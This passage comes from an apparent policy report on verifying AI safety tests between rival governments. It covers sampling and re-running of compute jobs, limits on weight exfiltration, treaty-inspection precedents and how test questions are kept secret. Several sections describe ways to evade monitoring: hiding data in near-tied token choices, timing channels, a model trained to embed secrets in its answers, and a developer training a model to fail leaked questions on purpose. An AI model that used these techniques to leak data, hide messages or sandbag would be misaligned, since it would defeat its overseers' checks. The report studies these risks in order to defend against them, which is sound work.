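The experiments covered only Nvidia chips. Results varied between runs for some compressed models, which used software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Most leading models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. These models generally gave repeatable results on real chips, but the imitation program does not yet handle them. Cankaya did not test training, where unpredictable ordering is more common, although fixed-order methods exist. Nobody has therefore shown that the program could check the short training run that turns a parent version into a reduced-safeguard model.

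#### How many jobs to check

If the host hides 300 forbidden jobs among the others and the observers re-run a random 1% of all jobs, each forbidden job has a 99% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all 300 escape is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the observers have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

This calculation does not depend on the total number of jobs, so a host with ten million jobs is as likely to be caught as one with a hundred thousand, though checking 1% of them takes more checks. The working paper uses the same arithmetic in reverse to show that if 1% of jobs are forbidden, 300 random checks have a 95.1% chance of finding at least one, however many jobs there are. Random checks can therefore deter a government that badly wants to avoid being caught even once.

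The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The host must commit to its records before it learns which jobs the observers will pick.
- The host must not be able to hide all its cheating in one large job. The chance of catching a single forbidden job is only 1%, and for ten it is just under 10%.
- A re-run must always expose a forbidden job. If it did so only half the time, the 95% would fall to about 78%.
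- Every job must leave a record. A job on a computer nobody declared has no chance of entering the sample.

The second assumption is the weakest for a test. Secretly training a large model takes many steps, but copying the test questions may take only one, which a 1% sample would almost certainly miss.

For a test, it is better to re-run everything than to check a sample. Sampling is used for commercial data centres because their whole output is too large to repeat, but 500 questions are a small load. Processing a finished answer is three to ten times faster than writing it, according to Rinberg and colleagues. However, the faster method rounds differently, so the results would match closely but not exactly. Tests of agents would take more care, because the checker has to feed the model the practice network's recorded responses in the right order.

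#### Proofs instead of re-runs

A zero-knowledge proof, the kind of cryptographic proof suggested for checking compliance with treaties, would remove the need for the sealed room. Rinberg and colleagues considered such proofs too slow for production because they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models about the size of Meta's Llama 2.

Cankaya is more hopeful, because one proof can cover a whole finished answer and only a sample of answers needs proving. In the experiment the working paper relies on, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, it could prove 500 answers of that length in less than five days. A model with a trillion parameters would take longer, and these proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly. Cankaya treats the proofs as a backup plan for now.

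#### Accounting for idle machines

Re-running the recorded jobs shows that they were genuine, but not that the computers were idle the rest of the time. Observers could compare the jobs with the computers' total capacity and ask what the computers were doing in any remaining hours. Power meters would help, since an idle chip should draw little electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes such sensors but notes unsolved problems in analysing their readings.

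A host can also exaggerate the work a job needed. Training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a host might report 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for a run that took 10²⁵, or the reverse. The difference could hide a good deal of other work.

Another check fills the computers' memory with random data and then requests pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If a computer returns them quickly enough, the data must be in its memory, which leaves no room for anything else. Fetching the data from another server would add one or two microseconds, a delay that good equipment should be able to detect. As far as Cankaya knows, no one has yet demonstrated this kind of timing check between neighbouring servers.

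Filling the memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their built-in drives takes hours. The wait could be worthwhile for a developer whose weights have been at a government site because the process, if it worked, would show that the test machines no longer held a copy. It could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

### Limiting what can leave

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, instead of the two bytes assumed earlier. The table shows how long it would take to copy the model out over connections of different speeds, and how long the 1.5-megabyte question set from the invented example would take.

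| Speed of the connection | Model of one terabyte | Questions of 1.5 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes per second | 100 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 100 kilobytes per second | About 116 days | 15 seconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 254 years | About 3 hours 20 minutes |

At 100 kilobytes per second, a thief using the whole line would need almost four months to send out the full model. During a week-long test, the thief could send out at most 6% of it.

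The 116-day figure also assumes that the thief copies the weights at one byte each, through a single line. Compressing them to four bits each would halve the time, with some loss of quality, and using ten such lines would cut the 116 days to less than 12. A site that runs one test after another for the same developer could leak a little each time, so someone has to track the total across tests. The limit also has to be enforced by equipment that the host cannot secretly change, and it does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

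Limited connections also help prevent forbidden jobs. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions exchange very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore describes limiting the connections between groups of chips as a promising way to keep them out of a large training run.

#### Secrets hidden in ordinary answers

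A limit on speed still lets the model's answers through, and a host or hacker who controls the machine can hide data in them. At many points in a sentence, two tokens are about equally good. Choosing the first could encode a 0 and the second a 1, and the answer would still read normally.

Re-running the answers with the same seed exposes most of this, because the altered tokens differ from those the model should have produced. Rinberg and colleagues tested the idea on open models of up to 30 billion parameters. For one model, the room left for hidden data was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. They calculated that, with this check, stealing a one-terabyte model over a connection that carries a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

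Cankaya and colleagues start from the same measurement but reach a much more worrying figure. They take the remainder to be about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full speed, this adds up to about 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimates differ mainly because a data centre of that size sends out far more text. Cankaya and colleagues also assume the worst case, in which the thief controls every answer.

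Theft is hard to tell from harmless rounding. The more recent *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one harmless mismatch in 41% to 87% of answers, depending on the model. An alarm set to go off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule classed as dangerous gave false alarms on nearly all honest traffic and completely missed the simpler of two attacks.

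The paper's own method adds up weak evidence over many answers, giving more weight to a mismatch when the two best tokens were far from tied. It caught the simpler attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers and raised no false alarms in the trials. The other attacker knew the seed and altered tokens only at near-ties. On one model, the method never caught this attacker within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

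Planners of a government test should assume that an attacker knows the seed, since a host that runs the model would normally have it. But a test produces much less text than a commercial service. If the model wrote ten million tokens, an attacker who hid 0.03 bits in each could leak less than 40 kilobytes. That is a negligible part of the weights but enough for an encryption key or a list of scores. Exact re-running would remove most of this opportunity, because any mismatch would then be grounds for an investigation.

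Even exact re-running cannot detect a hidden message that comes from the weights themselves, because it only confirms that the model's answers are the ones its weights produce. A developer could train a model to work secrets into its normal answers, and every re-run would then reproduce the message. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their protection, so the evaluator would have to guard against it by controlling who sees the answers.

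A host can also send signals by staging breakdowns, since the time at which an answer stops can carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a centre with 200,000 chips could leak about one kilobit a day this way without exceeding the normal rate of failures. Observers can similarly leak one bit if their computers in the sealed room deliberately return a wrong result, because the missing verdict is itself a signal. The working paper therefore suggests agreeing on a maximum number of faults.

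### Guarding the hardware

The gateway is only useful if every signal passes through it. A hidden cable or small radio transmitter would defeat it. Cankaya therefore wants guards or cameras to watch continuously who enters and what equipment they touch. The observers' sensors would monitor for unusual radio signals and sounds, and would send out only an alarm. Inspectors would check the splitters and other simple parts at random, and could take one to a laboratory at short notice. The host might insist that inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who would watch one another.

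Information can also leak through the power supply, because a computer can vary the electricity it draws. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second with filters, shielding and deliberate noise, but does not expect to stop them completely. The last row of the table shows why this may be good enough for the weights. The questions and the sealed room need much stricter protection. In the sealed room, the observers' own machines handle the host's secrets, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room may be as small as three racks, so heavy protection is at least affordable.

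*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how the two sides would share the job of securing such a room. The observers would supply and run the computers, while the host would control the space around them, block radio signals and search people on the way out. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for having the host's staff accompany inspectors at all times.

None of this has faced a determined attack. The working paper is a draft and asks security experts to find its mistakes. Its target of installing the system within weeks or months is a design requirement, not a forecast based on experience. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in 2025 that a state could probably get around technical checks of this kind until researchers made substantial progress.

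### Computers nobody declared

Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared computers out of their design. If A runs a forbidden job on an undeclared computer in another building, the gateway records nothing unusual. If all 300 forbidden jobs run on such computers, the chance of catching them drops from 95% to zero.

To find such computers, governments would have to track the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and many small sites can now train a model together. Inspectors would count chips at the factory or at known sites and later check that they were still where they should be. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage could reveal some of what inspectors miss.

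How much a hidden computer matters depends on what the test is for. It cannot change the result of a properly guarded test, since it has no connection to the test machines. Monitoring the test cluster may be enough if B wants to know only whether one particular model is safe to release, but if B has agreed to hold back its own models as long as A does the same, it also needs to know what A is running elsewhere.

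## What observers may see of a model they did not train

A foreign observer at a test mostly watches other people work. In the invented example, B's observers stand in a guarded building in A while A's testers put 500 classified questions to a model that the observers may not touch. Before B's government relies on the result, its observers need reasons to believe five things:

- The machine is running the model that the developer will release, or a declared variant of it.
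- The questions are hard and cover the abilities that worry both governments.
- The testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance.
- The score follows from the answers the model gave.
- The result will still hold when people start using the model.

Hashes and traffic records can help establish which model ran. To check the rest of the evaluation, observers would normally want to read the questions, prompts and answers, all of which contain secrets.

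### What watching a test can give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, describes four risks of cooperation between rivals. It could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden way into a shared system. Bucknall and colleagues judge evaluations harder to share than research on verification methods, partly because a joint test may require privileged access to the model. How much a joint test exposes also depends on its subject, ranging from little for biased answers to potentially a great deal for hacking ability.

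The weights are fairly safe from people who only watch, but they are at risk if an observer can plug a device into the machine. A photograph of a screen captures about a page of text, or three kilobytes. Even if a screen displayed the weights, an observer would need some 670 million photographs to record the two-terabyte model, compared with only 500 to record the test questions.

Observers can learn about a model's **architecture** more easily. To write each token, the chips have to read the weights they need from memory, so a model's speed reveals something about its design. Suppose a trillion-parameter model runs on 20 chips that can together read 80 terabytes a second, and it writes 200 tokens a second in a single conversation. The chips can read at most 0.4 terabytes per token, or 200 billion parameters at two bytes each. An observer who knew the model's size and hardware could time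 its output and conclude that it uses no more than a fifth of its weights for each token, unless its software drafts several tokens at once. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could give away other strategic information.

**Methods of drawing out a model's abilities** are harder to protect, because observers need to see them and could then reuse them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. An observer who saw a new method of this kind could pass it to B's developers the same day. A could prevent this by hiding its prompts, but then B could not tell whether the test was thorough.

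A rival could also train its own model on the outputs, a technique called distillation. The answers to 500 questions, at 1,000 words each, would give it half a million words, which is very little training data. But with free access to a model that writes 150 words a second, it could collect almost 400 million words in 30 days.

The outputs may also contain **dangerous knowledge**. A graded transcript is more dangerous than an ungraded one because the grades show which of the model's instructions would work. In nuclear matters, a host may have no right to share such material even with a friendly state. According to a UK government report (2012) on an inspection exercise with Norway, the host must prevent disclosure both to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to protect its own security.

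### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms inspectors have dealt with secrets like these for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors, none of whom may come from either country. The inspected country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

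The host and the inspectors then negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists measures the host may take:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present or absent
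- have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The host must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to settle the concern another way. The inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, which gives the host a reason not to hide too much.

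The country that asked for the inspection may send an observer, whose position is similar to that of B's observers. The observer goes only where the host allows, can make recommendations to the inspectors and hears what they find. The observer also has the right to contact the embassy throughout the inspection. An AI test would have to restrict that right, because a short phone call is enough to pass on a test question or a useful prompt.

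Managed access under the convention protects secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, such as a company's manufacturing process. In an AI test, however, the model under inspection is itself secret, and so are many of its answers. Inspectors of nuclear missiles faced a more similar problem.

### Counting covered warheads under START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, set the number of warheads that each type of missile counted as carrying. Inspectors had to confirm that a missile carried no more than that number without learning how the warheads were designed. Each warhead sits in a reentry vehicle, the shell that protects it on the way down. The US State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* describes what happened when the host showed them at a special site:

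1. The inspectors checked that the site held no other reentry vehicles, then watched the exits or sealed them.
2. The host opened the front of the missile, out of the inspectors' sight if it wished, and could put covers over the reentry vehicles. Inspectors could examine the covers beforehand and measure any hard ones.
3. The inspectors looked at the covered objects for up to 15 minutes from a place no more than five metres away, and counted them.
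4. If the host said that one of the objects was not a reentry vehicle, it had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction.
5. If the host had prepared the missile out of sight, the inspectors could search the site again for anything removed from it.

The treaty also restricted the inspectors. Each side could object to individuals on the other's list of inspectors, under the US State Department's *Inspection Protocol*. Escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout their stay and examined their equipment each time it entered the country, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the permitted equipment, including a neutron detector, a calculator and a measuring tape.

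START's procedure worked with the covers on because the inspectors had a narrow question to answer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that these inspections checked only that a missile did not exceed its maximum number of warheads. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors checked the actual number. Two governments could similarly begin AI inspections with a narrow claim, such as a score below 40% on an agreed test, and hide everything that observers don't need to see to check it.

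### Devices that answer only yes or no

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and displays only whether the object meets an agreed condition. Norway and the United Kingdom began building one together in 2007. Plutonium gives off gamma rays that reveal its mix of isotopes (forms of the element with different masses), but the exact mix in a warhead may be secret. Their device therefore displays only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold.

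Norway and the United Kingdom each built a prototype from an agreed design (Hoibraten, 2011). In an early exercise, which used radioactive cobalt in place of fissile material, a green light meant that fissile material was present and a red light meant that it was not. By 2012 the partners were measuring real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They also wrote the software in two different ways to see which would be easier for a suspicious partner to check. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) stresses that the device was still a research tool and would be hard to use in a real inspection.

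An exercise in December 2010 showed why. Norwegians played inspectors on a first visit to a storage building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment to plan how to use such a detector. The British hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process, and they never settled on a way to use the detector because they could not rule out that the host might fool it. The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help, so the visit might have gone better with a more cooperative host. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that both sides should agree on detailed procedures well before a visit, and that sharing some classified information, for example about a building's security, can be worthwhile.

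For an AI test, the equivalent device would mark the answers in private and show a green light if the score was below 40%. Repeated use with different thresholds would gradually reveal the score. A test of 500 questions has 501 possible scores, and nine uses are enough to identify the right one, because nine yes-or-no results allow 512 combinations. If observers could also choose which questions to include, they could find out how the model did on each one. Both sides therefore have to fix the threshold and the question set in advance.

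A single light also does not show how close the result was. A model that would get 41% right on average has about a 31% chance of scoring below 40% on any given set of 500 questions. Observers would then see the same green light as for a model that got almost everything wrong. The parties could reduce the problem by setting the threshold a few points below the level that worries them.

### The joint nuclear tests of 1988

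A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it by 1988, and Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately from a distance. The two governments disagreed about the best method of measurement, but they agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from both countries would measure one explosion at each country's test site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the explosions would be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

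The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments measured how quickly the cable shortened, which indicated the size of the explosion. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to the Soviet site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviets even invited the Americans to drill a hole there with an American rig.

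The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The White House declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988), a generous assessment of a method it had been promoting. But the experiment did help the two sides agree on how to check compliance with the treaty, which came into force in 1990.

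An Energy Department official told the Los Angeles Times that the Nevada explosion's only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). No country's compliance depended on it, so both sides could concentrate on whether the instruments worked. That test cost $25 million, and an AI version would cost far less. Two rivals could run an open-weight model in front of each other, each with its own unclassified questions, and compare results without bringing any secret weights. One team could also cheat on purpose to see whether the other team's observers noticed.

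### What the record of past treaties suggests

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) compared 99 inspection and compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an institution in 4.9%. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of countries inspecting each other.

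The analysis came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, and the article gives rates without the counts behind them. A rate of 4.9% could be two cases out of 41. If so, one more case would reduce the tenfold difference to about six and a half times. The remote-monitoring figure may also reflect the scale of the monitoring more than the type of inspector. The article's examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency, which covers more than 1,300 facilities, and the 337-facility network that detects nuclear tests. The figures also don't measure how often remote monitoring detected cheating.

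Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous remote monitoring as the main way to check compliance with a future AI treaty, with site visits when something looks wrong. That makes sense for an agreement covering many data centres, but on-site observers are more practical for a week-long test in one building. Rival pairs of countries have also usually relied on observers. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left.

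### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Inspectors could monitor missiles by watching trucks because missiles are large. Under START, inspectors who measured a container and found it too small for a missile did not need to look inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors record vehicles leaving a site but exempts people on foot from inspection. That rule would be useless for an AI test, because a person could carry out a trained model on a device in their pocket. Destroying a warhead also reduces the number in existence by one, but observers who see a model deleted learn little about how many copies remain.

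AI computers also serve many purposes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A cluster used only for testing avoids much of this difficulty, but someone still has to judge whether a model's ability is dangerous, which is harder than detecting a chemical.

Test results also go out of date quickly. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, but AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Even if the weights stay the same, someone may find a better prompt or connect the model to a better tool after the observers leave, so an agreement would need to let them return.

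Finally, good observers will be hard to hire. B needs people who can tell whether testers are making a serious attempt to draw out a model's abilities, and those are the people AI companies most want to employ. Senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000.

### Practical limits on observers

No foreign rival is known to have observed a government test of a closed model, so the limits in the table are still only proposals for such tests. Some are already used in easier settings. Companies planning a merger, for example, may use a "clean team", a small group that reads both sides' confidential material and passes on only its conclusions.

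| Limit | What it protects | What observers lose | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct prompting | Dangerous answers and material for training a rival model | The chance to follow up an odd answer | Used in a mild form in 2025, when staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea read transcripts of tests that other institutes had run on open models |
| Supervised terminals | Questions, transcripts and the host's network | Freedom to explore the records unwatched | Proposed for AI; escorts and controlled equipment were standard under START |
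| Delayed or redacted transcripts | Architecture, test methods and dangerous details | Early warning, and certainty that the record is complete | Proposed; Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for company boards and some regulators, and redacted ones for others |
| Vetted clean team | Whatever the team agrees not to pass on | Their own judgement of the evidence | Used within one country, when cleared Anthropic staff read the nuclear agency's list of warning signs; proposed across borders |
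| No personal devices | Questions and transcripts | Little | Routine in rooms cleared for classified work; proposed for visits to AI companies |

The ban on prompting limits observers the most, because they can only read what somebody else chose to ask. Unlike testers, they can't rephrase a question when the model gives a strange answer. One compromise is to let observers write follow-up questions for A's testers to put to the model. The testers could refuse a question but would have to record the refusal.

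Both sides have to trust the supervised terminals. The Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew over and photographed each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own aircraft, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. At a test site, A could supply the terminals and B could inspect a few chosen at random.

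A dishonest host can easily use redaction to remove embarrassing answers. To limit this, the host can hash each complete transcript before anyone edits it and give the observers the hashes. If there is a dispute, a clean team can compare the original with the redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although rivals would have to agree on a system they both trust.

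Delaying transcripts works well to keep observers from timing the model, since a transcript released an hour later need not show how fast the model wrote it. Longer delays can defeat the purpose of observing. If a developer plans to release its model in 30 days, a transcript that arrives after two months can't influence the release decision.

### Who sees what in the invented example

Suppose that A and B have agreed to hold back any model that scores 40% or more, and that both accept a neutral secretariat modelled on the OPCW. Its staff come from neither country. One possible division looks like this:

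| | Weights | Questions | Transcripts | Scores | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Full access before and after the test; holds the decryption key | None | None, apart from extracts that A's institute clears for fixing the model | Overall score and general weaknesses | Every use of its weights, without the content of the questions |
| **A's testers** | Can run the model but not copy it | All | All | All | All |
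| **B's observers** | Hash only | Topics, number and a hash fixed before the test | None from the classified questions; full ones from a small unclassified set | Above or below 40% | Hashes of the traffic, the list of jobs and a view of the exits |
| **Neutral secretariat** | Hash only | A random sample, read on site | The same sample, read on site | Exact score, which it does not pass to B | All except the content of questions outside the sample |

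The random sample lets B learn something about the quality of questions it can't read. If A had included 100 easy questions among the 500 to make the set look harmless, a sample of 20 would have about a 1% chance of missing all of them. A would show 4% of its questions to the secretariat and none to B.

B's observers also see a small set of unclassified questions in full, with prompts and answers. This shows them how A's testers work, provided that the testers make the same effort on the classified questions. The secretariat can check whether they do by comparing the prompts in its sample. A could still keep its most valuable prompting methods out of the unclassified set, but then B would have to take the secretariat's word that the hidden methods were better.

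A would have to trust the secretariat's staff with some of its secrets. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its territory, and staff face penalties for improper disclosure. Similar rules would help here, as would a right to object to individual staff members, like the one in START. A would probably still refuse to show foreigners any question about nuclear weapons, so B would have to accept a weaker check on that subject.

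Nobody has set up such a secretariat for AI. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 nuclear inspection tools and rated one of them, which relies on confidential reports of a data centre's hardware to a central body, as having low feasibility for now. It would need an organisation with the power to demand the reports. A secretariat for agreed tests could work with less power because A would invite it in, but the two governments would still have to create and pay for it.

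Without the secretariat, B's observers have no independent evidence about the classified questions. They could ask A for a larger unclassified set, or A could let one or two vetted people from B read a sample under guard. In the second case, A would be trusting those people not to share or use what they read after they returned home.

### The objection that observers are watching a staged show

An obvious objection to this table is that B's observers see a hash, a list of jobs and a green light, all produced in a building that A controls. Arms control experts have long had the same worry. Persbo and Bjorningstad ask how an inspector who is kept away while a warhead is dismantled can know that the parts shown afterwards came from it and not from a hidden stock. Specialists call the underlying difficulty the initialization problem. Later checks on an object mean little until an inspector has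 established that it is what its owner says it is.

One answer is to let observers make choices that the host cannot predict. START inspectors chose which missile to examine, and the host had to show them that one. B's observers could choose the order of the questions, which machine runs the test and which transcripts the secretariat reads. They could also bring sealed questions. A's testers would have to see these to put them to the model, so B would use only questions it was willing to reveal. If the model scored low on A's questions and high on B's, that would suggest that A had chosen questions that understate the model's abilities.

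B can also compare the demonstration with the product once it is on sale. If the public version does much better than the tested one supposedly did, A should explain the difference. This check is impossible for a model that is not on general sale, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1.

Norway and the United Kingdom give a broader reply by distinguishing trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. B can distrust A completely and still be confident in a result if cheating would have required A to fake many separate things consistently. Their 2015 paper argues that individually weak checks can together be strong enough, but this is true only if the checks fail independently. The hash, the job list and the green light in the table could all be false if A had secretly altered the one machine that produces them.

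These replies make it harder for A to substitute another model or invent a score. They are less useful for detecting a genuine model that its developer has trained to fail, since it would do badly on both A's and B's questions. B's best chance of catching that is the comparison with the public product after release.

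## Keeping the test questions and results secret

Governments keep test questions secret because some would help a reader build a weapon or break into a network, and because a model that has trained on the questions gets a score that no longer reflects its ability. An evaluator can restore the test's accuracy by writing new questions, but nobody can take back leaked knowledge of a weapon.

### What a question can teach

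A question that measures a dangerous ability has to concern a step that is hard to work out from public sources. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which of four materials could replace a restricted one. Anyone who reads it learns that one of the four works, and can try them all without the answer key. Similarly, a hacking exercise that relies on a flaw the software's maker has not fixed reveals that flaw to anyone who obtains the exercise.

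A full set of test questions reveals more than the individual questions do, because it shows which attacks a government worries about and which it may have overlooked. US classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that the individual facts do not.

### How leaks distort scores

Many leaks are accidental. Developers collect training text from the internet, and some of it contains copies of published tests. Questions can also leak through remote testing, because the prompts reach the developer's servers as readable text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with a contract and a promise not to log anything, the evaluator has to trust that no copy ends up in a later training run. It cites a 2024 analysis by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly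 half of 31 models, and a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues that found that scores are more inflated when more material leaks and when the model is larger.

The effect varies widely between models. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems that three national institutes later gave to Llama. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

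In a test for dangerous abilities, a leak can raise or lower a model's score. In the invented example, two countries hold back any model that scores 40% or more on 500 questions. A model that would normally get 35% right would average just over 40% if it had memorised only 40 of the answers, so an accidental leak could delay its release. A dishonest developer could use a leak to lower the score instead. If its model would normally score 45%, the developer could train it to fail 60 leaked questions, and the average would drop to 39.6%. The second case is worse for a government, because it would release a model it had agreed to hold back.

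Evaluators can look for leaks by writing a new set of equally hard questions and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. Small leaks are hard to detect this way because, with 500 questions in each set, a gap of up to about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from testing several versions of a model and choosing the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and then published the best performer. In a government test, the developer would pick the version that looked least dangerous. If a model averaging 41% has a 31% chance of scoring below 40% on one attempt, it has about a 67% chance of doing so at least once in three independent attempts. The real figure would be lower because versions of the same model facing the same questions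 would not be fully independent, but evaluators still need to count every run.

An evaluator could avoid showing the developer any questions by running the model itself. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

### Who writes the questions and who may read them

In the United States, who writes the test questions depends on the subject. The NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, supplies the nuclear expertise, and companies such as Scale write some unclassified questions. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for the classified cyber benchmark. The NSA probably writes much of it, because the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, describes CISA as "in tatters" after the administration cut a third of its staff and forced out nearly all its senior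 career officials.

A question that draws on classified information has the same classification as its source, even if the author rewords the information. The same rule applies to the answer key and any transcript that repeats the question. Most of the documents for a classified test are therefore classified before anyone reads the model's answers.

To see this material, a developer's employee normally needs a security clearance and a reason to know the particular information. Signing a non-disclosure agreement is not enough. A company also needs government approval to store classified documents. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign, so the researcher best able to fix a problem in a model may not be allowed to learn what the problem is.

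An engineer who is cleared to read the test questions and then goes back to training models may steer the training towards them without meaning to. The safest person to clear is probably an employee who works on safeguards and has no part in choosing training data. However, the engineers who train the model would then have to make changes without knowing the reasons.

### When the model's answers are classified

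Nuclear weapons information has its own secrecy law. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which it kept when it rewrote the law in 1954. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Everything in these areas is Restricted Data unless the government has removed it from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to review and mark it first.

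The Energy Department's rules let it classify nuclear weapons information even when private people produced it without government help. A model trained only on public text might combine scattered facts into a correct design detail that is still secret. Under the department's view of the law, that answer could be Restricted Data as soon as the model generated it, even on a company's own server.

The courts have never settled whether the government can enforce the law that far. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author said was based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the free-speech question. A classified test mostly avoids the dispute, because the testers already work under secrecy rules and can treat every answer as classified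 until a reviewer decides otherwise.

No equivalent statute covers chemical, biological or cyber information. It becomes classified only if an authorised official decides that disclosure would damage national security, and only if the government owns the information, controls it or had it produced. A chatbot's answer in a government test could qualify because the government asked for it, but the same answer to an ordinary customer rarely would.

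The grades given to a model's answers can be as sensitive as the answers themselves. If a model proposes five ways of solving a weapons problem, a reader without expertise may not know which one works, but could find out from the grader's marks. Even a score for a narrow topic could reveal more than officials want if the topic contained only a few questions.

### Where the logs go

Logs of a test can exist outside the evaluator's computer. In a remote test, the developer's servers may automatically record the prompts to detect misuse. If a second AI model marks the answers, the questions and answers also go to that model, which another company may run. A classified test therefore needs its marking model on the same protected network as the model under test. Backup systems can create further copies.

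The American testing bodies have published little about how long they keep transcripts or who can read them later. Under the general rules, classified logs must stay on approved systems or in approved storage. Deleting the files is not enough to destroy them, because data can survive on a drive. The NSA's standard for solid-state drives is to grind them into particles no more than two millimetres across.

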